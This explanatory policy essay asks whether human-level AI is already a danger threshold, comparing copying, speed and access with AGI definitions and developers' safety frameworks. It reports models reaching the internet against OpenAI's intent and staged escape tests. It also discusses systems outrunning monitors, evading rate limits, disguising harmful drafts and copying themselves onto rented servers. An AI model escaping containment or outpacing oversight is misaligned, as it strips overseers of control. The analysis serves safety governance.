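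Karnofsky's argument shows that human-level ability could be enough for a catastrophe, but not how likely one is. It also gives developers a reason to test a system's aims carefully before running many copies of it, because every copy would start with the same faults.

### Whether AI would stop at human level

Bostrom expects AI to stay at human level only very briefly. In *Superintelligence*, he compares AI progress to a train that will probably pass the human station without slowing down. A machine that had just learned to reason as well as a person would already have a computer's other advantages, such as speed and easy copying. It could also help design a better machine. On this view, precautions have to be ready before AI reaches human level, because there will be little time to prepare them afterwards.

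Test scores give this view some support. In *A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks led, GPT-5 earned all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories. Raising the weakest scores to human level wouldn't lower the strongest, so the first system to match people at everything would already be well ahead of them at many things.

Memory is a weaker example of a machine's advantages. Language models have far more knowledge than any person, according to AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, but they retain almost nothing from one task to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. A model that thought 100 times faster than a person but forgot each task after finishing it wouldn't gain a century of experience in a year.

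Human-level AI may also have fewer unused advantages than Bostrom supposed. He suggested that a human-level system able to read very fast would learn a great deal once it had access to the internet. Critics replied that it would already have read most of the internet while learning to read that well, and language models did develop this way. If extra chips were cheap and helpful, developers would also have bought them long before AI reached human level. These gains come gradually as AI approaches that level.

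Bostrom's defenders can answer that some resources are useless to a system until it understands enough. A system that can't do research, for example, gains nothing from a laboratory. That is possible, but they need to explain why understanding would arrive suddenly. Current estimates of AI's effect on AI research don't settle whether it would, since the feedback seems too weak for an intelligence explosion today but could become much stronger. People can study many human-level systems and correct their mistakes if the human-level stage lasts ten years, but they can learn almost nothing from it if it lasts a month.

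### When people can't keep up

Supporters of a separate limit on speed argue that human supervisors can't work faster just because the model does. A model writing 150 tokens a second produces as much in 17 minutes as a person can read in eight hours. Beyond some speed, they argue, the supervisor is no longer checking the work, even if that is still officially their job.

Many copies cause the same problem, since ten models writing at a tenth of that rate would give the supervisor just as much to read. But a faster system can also get further before anyone responds. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September 2026 incident in which a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI's monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later.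 That is a quick response, but in those 18 minutes a 100x system could do 30 hours of thinking at human speed.

By November, OpenAI could stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). In 35 seconds, a human-level system running 100 times faster than a person could do nearly an hour of human thinking, and one running 10 times faster could do about six minutes.

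It is hard to decide where to put the limit. Nothing special happens at 10x or 100x, and how much faster a system is than people varies from task to task. A company could also cross the limit overnight by moving the same model to faster chips. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, that how fast a system solves problems depends partly on how it thinks, but also on its hardware and network connection.

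A more workable rule would count a system as too fast if it could do serious harm before the people and machines supervising it could stop it. A 10x system could be too fast for a company that leaves it unattended over a weekend, while a 100x system might be acceptable at a bank that holds every payment for a day. This rule is harder to write into law than a fixed speed limit, but it takes each system's safeguards into account.

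### What a system can reach

Others doubt that any single threshold makes sense, because AI ability is uneven. *A Definition of AGI* lists several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before a system matches people at everything. One could carry out complicated attacks on power grids or banks, and another could do all the work of AI research without human help. A regulator who waited for models to reach human level at long-term memory might not act until well after either existed.

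*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that a system's risk depends on who uses it, for what, and how, as well as on its ability. The paper grades autonomy separately from ability, on a scale from no AI at all, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator or expert, to an agent that acts entirely on its own. The same model could answer a doctor's questions in one hospital and prescribe drugs without approval in another.

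Broad ability may have less effect on society than people expect. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that a technology also has to keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to other inventions before it changes society as a whole.

Limiting access is an unreliable safeguard because capable systems can widen their own access. OpenAI's agents reached the internet in July and its model did so in September, though OpenAI intended neither. A more capable system would presumably find more ways to do this. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments. These tests help, but they can't show that a future model won't find an escape route that current models missed.

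People also give systems more authority as those systems become more useful. In June 2026, agents at OpenAI's research organisation still did less work than its people. The agents later reached 3.1 workdays of effort for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A researcher running several agents can't approve every step without losing much of the benefit.

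### Twelve cases

These views are easier to compare on the same set of cases. Suppose a system reasons about as well as a competent person, and nobody has verified its aims. It may run at 1, 10 or 100 times human speed, as one copy or a million. With narrow access, it can only read the documents people give it and write drafts for them to approve. With wide access, it can use the internet, spend a company's money and run programs on other computers without asking.

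The table shows the speeds at which each view would call for stricter precautions than a company would take with a human contractor.

| Case | Copying is the danger | AI won't stop at human level | Speed is the danger | Access is the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy, narrow access | None, if it can't copy itself | All | 100x | None |
| One copy, wide access | All | All | 10x and 100x | All |
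| A million copies, narrow access | All | All | 100x | None |
| A million copies, wide access | All | All | 10x and 100x | All |

Under Karnofsky's argument about copying, the verdict changes when a single copy gets wide access, because that copy might then become a million. Someone who worries mainly about speed can accept a 10x system with narrow access, since it has to wait for approvals. At 100x, the reviewer may fall behind and start approving drafts unread. Bostrom's view is the same throughout the table, because it depends on how soon a better system would follow.

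Speed alone is a poor guide to the risk from a million copies that have wide access and run at human speed. They do as much thinking as 10,000 copies running 100 times faster, and an ordinary company couldn't supervise either group. A single human-speed copy with wide access is less alarming at first, but unlike a human contractor, it could rent a server and become a hundred copies.

Access alone is a doubtful measure of the risk from a million copies with narrow access. If each copy writes one draft a day and each draft takes five minutes to check, the company needs more than 10,000 full-time reviewers. It will probably hire fewer and let most drafts through without review, which will give the copies wide access in practice. Something similar could happen with a single copy running at 100 times human speed, which would also have the equivalent of 100 days of thinking between daily approvals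 to make a harmful draft look innocent.

Whether human-level ability is already the threshold therefore depends more on a system's access than on its speed, but higher speed and more copies both make it harder to keep access narrow. This supports stricter precautions for any human-level system with wide access, even one that runs at human speed. For a system with narrow access, speed is a good reason to check whether the people approving its work can still read it.

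### Speed in definitions of AGI

Speed was part of the earliest known definition of artificial general intelligence. In 1997, the physicist Mark Gubrud described systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Most later definitions focus on which tasks a system can do.

Morris and colleagues rank general systems by comparing them with skilled adults. A Competent system does at least as well as the median adult on most mental tasks, an Expert one reaches the 90th percentile, and a Virtuoso one the 99th. A Superhuman system outperforms everyone. None of these levels requires a particular speed, so a system that does median work is Competent whether it runs at human speed or a hundred times faster. Speed matters only if a task has a deadline. For example, a system that takes an hour to answer each question can't run a telephone helpline.

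"Levels of AGI" says that a Competent system might bring rapid social change, but it places most of the extreme risks at the Virtuoso level and above. It also warns that AI could move from one level to the next faster than regulation or diplomacy could follow. That warning is about the pace of AI progress, not how fast any one system thinks.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that such a scheme offers a range of levels instead of one threshold. Google DeepMind also hasn't set a procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. A regulator who wanted to use the levels would have to decide those details, and developers would have an interest in the result.

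GPT-5 finished office tasks in a ninetieth of the experts' time, but *A Definition of AGI* gives it three points out of ten for speed, one of the ten abilities the paper measures. GPT-4 got the same score. Both models earned their points for reading, writing and simple arithmetic, and got none for tests such as reacting to a signal, picking out the angriest of several voices or drawing circles with a mouse.

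The score shows only where a system falls short of people, so AI Frontiers discusses speed as a shortcoming that developers still need to fix. Somebody who worries that systems will run too fast for people to oversee would learn little from the score.

Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of ten mental abilities but recommend measuring it for all of them. They note that a system that fixes a software bug in one minute is much more useful than one that takes six hours. Measuring speed for each ability would also show supervisors where they are most likely to fall behind.

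These definitions also compare AI with different groups of people. Morris and colleagues compare it with adults who have the relevant skill, Hendrycks and colleagues with a well-educated adult, and Burnell and colleagues with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Most people in that last group can't write a computer program, so a system could program better than the median person in it and still be useless to a software company. Anyone who makes human-level ability a legal threshold would have to choose one of these groups.

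### What the developers' thresholds measure

AI developers have set thresholds of their own. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two, called High and Critical. The company won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches Critical, the company also requires safeguards during development.

For AI that improves AI, the High threshold means roughly that the model helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a capable mid-career engineer would. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it is a "superhuman research-scientist", or if it helps produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

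Other companies chose similar measures. Anthropic's 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at fully automating an entry-level researcher's work and a higher one at dramatically accelerating AI progress. Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework covered both automating research teams and substantially accelerating progress.

These thresholds all concern how much research AI does or how quickly research advances, and none limits how fast a system thinks. A million copies running at human speed could cross them, while a system that ran a hundred times faster but was bad at research would not. This makes sense if the danger is an intelligence explosion, but it is less useful for supervising a fast system that does other work, such as managing a company's accounts.

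A threshold based on calendar time can also give a late warning. If progress has to run at five times its 2024 pace for three months before OpenAI can be sure, the company will by then have made 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace. The "superhuman research-scientist" test is meant to give an earlier warning, but *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI hasn't explained how to recognise such a system. It also points out that outside groups checked GPT-5.5 for biological and computer-security risks, but nobody outside OpenAI checked it for self-improvement.

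*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also reports that when the framework came out, OpenAI had not yet specified what it would do about models that crossed the highest threshold, Critical.

OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks has no time limit either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a Critical model as one that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model would qualify whether it needed a month or an hour to do this, though the slower one would be much easier to defend against.

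Even when a threshold is based on ability, it can be unclear whether a model has reached it. After the attack on Hugging Face, experts quoted by Fortune (2026) disagreed about whether OpenAI's models had already reached the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought OpenAI had a lot of explaining to do if they hadn't. Another expert suggested that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system.

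Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting its safety framework in August 2026. In November, OpenAI described new safeguards for the research, internal use, and release stages. A model has to pass a safety review before each new stage, and OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access. These rules limit access and slow down releases, but they don't limit how fast a model can think.

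Some laws refer to speed. Under the European Union's MiFID II rules, a firm can count as a high-frequency trader if its programs send an average of at least two messages a second about a single security. Such firms must be authorised and keep detailed records of their orders. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is vaguer. It lists high velocity, meaning that harm may arrive before anyone can prevent it, among the features that can make a risk more serious.

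The trading rule shows that a law can define fast operation by counting something measurable, but its threshold of two per second would work badly for AI agents. In the attack on Hugging Face, the actions that investigators reconstructed came at a rate of only one every 11 seconds on the busiest day.

### Ways to slow a system down

Bostrom used the word "stunting" for deliberately limiting an AI's mental abilities or information, for example by running it on slow hardware. He noted that a system with too few limits may still be clever enough to escape them, but that too many limits make it just ordinary software.

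Slower hardware gives supervisors more time, but it may encourage a developer to run more copies. A company with enough chips for 100 copies at 100x could use them to run at least 1,000 copies at 10x. The total amount of thinking would be just as large, and the additional copies would make Karnofsky's worry more serious. The speed limit also applies only on the company's own machines, so anyone who stole the model could run it faster elsewhere. For a hospital or a company under attack, the harm from a slow system might outweigh the gain in safety.

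A mandatory delay before risky actions take effect would still let the system think quickly. If OpenAI's monitors take 15 minutes to raise an alert, staff take three minutes to open it and 30 to decide, and the shutdown takes 35 seconds, the whole response takes about 49 minutes. With an hour's delay on every payment, people could cancel a bad one before the money moved, whether the system ran at human speed or 100 times faster. Unlike an approval requirement, the delay doesn't require anyone to review harmless payments.

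Delays add up when each action depends on the one before. Twenty such actions would take at least 20 hours, even for an infinitely fast system. The method also fails if the monitors don't notice anything wrong, and it doesn't suit work such as a live conversation or defence against an intruder.

A rate limit would cap the number of outside actions that all copies of a system can take together. At one action a minute, the 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face would have taken 12 days instead of four and a half. But between actions, a 100x system could do as much thinking as a person does in 100 minutes, so the limit does little against a careful plan with few steps. A system could also get around the limit easily if one action can start a program that does a thousand things. AI agents already write programs for nearly everything, so the limit would have to apply to what the programs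 do. Ordinary software work, which involves thousands of small commands, would become very slow.

Closer monitoring may reduce output less than any of these limits. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its computing needs, so the company would get about 17 percent less work done with the same chips. The five-minute approvals described earlier, given after every hour's worth of work, would slow a 100x system to 11x. But monitoring doesn't prevent anything by itself, so it works best with delays or an automatic shutdown.

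### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

People could also slow the development of new systems. In July 2026, about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Clark reports that the signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they didn't ask for an immediate pause. They warned that AI might improve faster than people could understand or control it, and thought society might need a way to gain time. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

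A company that slows down by itself may lose customers and staff without making anyone safer, if a less careful rival takes its place. Clark calls pacing a "giant collective action problem" for this reason. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 framework left open the possibility of releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025).

Some companies have nevertheless slowed down on their own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites the attack on Hugging Face, Astra's growing ability and rapid progress in the company's own research as reasons to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI later held back GPT-6.1 Astra. A company can reverse such a decision whenever it likes, and outsiders can't easily check how closely the company follows it.

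In September, OpenAI proposed international technical standards that would include shared measures of how far AI is automating its own development and rules requiring an immediate review if human oversight is lost, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Governments would decide whether to make the standards law, and OpenAI did not want them to become a system for licensing or approving models. It also called for clear criteria for slowing or stopping development, according to Arab48's *أوبن إيه آي" تحذر من مخاطر التطوير الذاتي للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

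Shared measures may achieve little if nobody has to act on them. Requiring approval before release would be a stronger check, but it would delay useful products and give officials the hard job of judging systems that their developers don't fully understand. OpenAI expects automated research to make AI cheaper, improve safety research and help defend critical infrastructure, and slower progress would postpone these benefits.

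Slowing development also would not slow the systems that already exist. If all companies stopped training new models for a year, they could still move their existing models to faster chips and run more copies. A model that ran at 10 times human speed when the pause began might run at 20 times human speed when it ended, so its supervisors would have half as long to catch a mistake.
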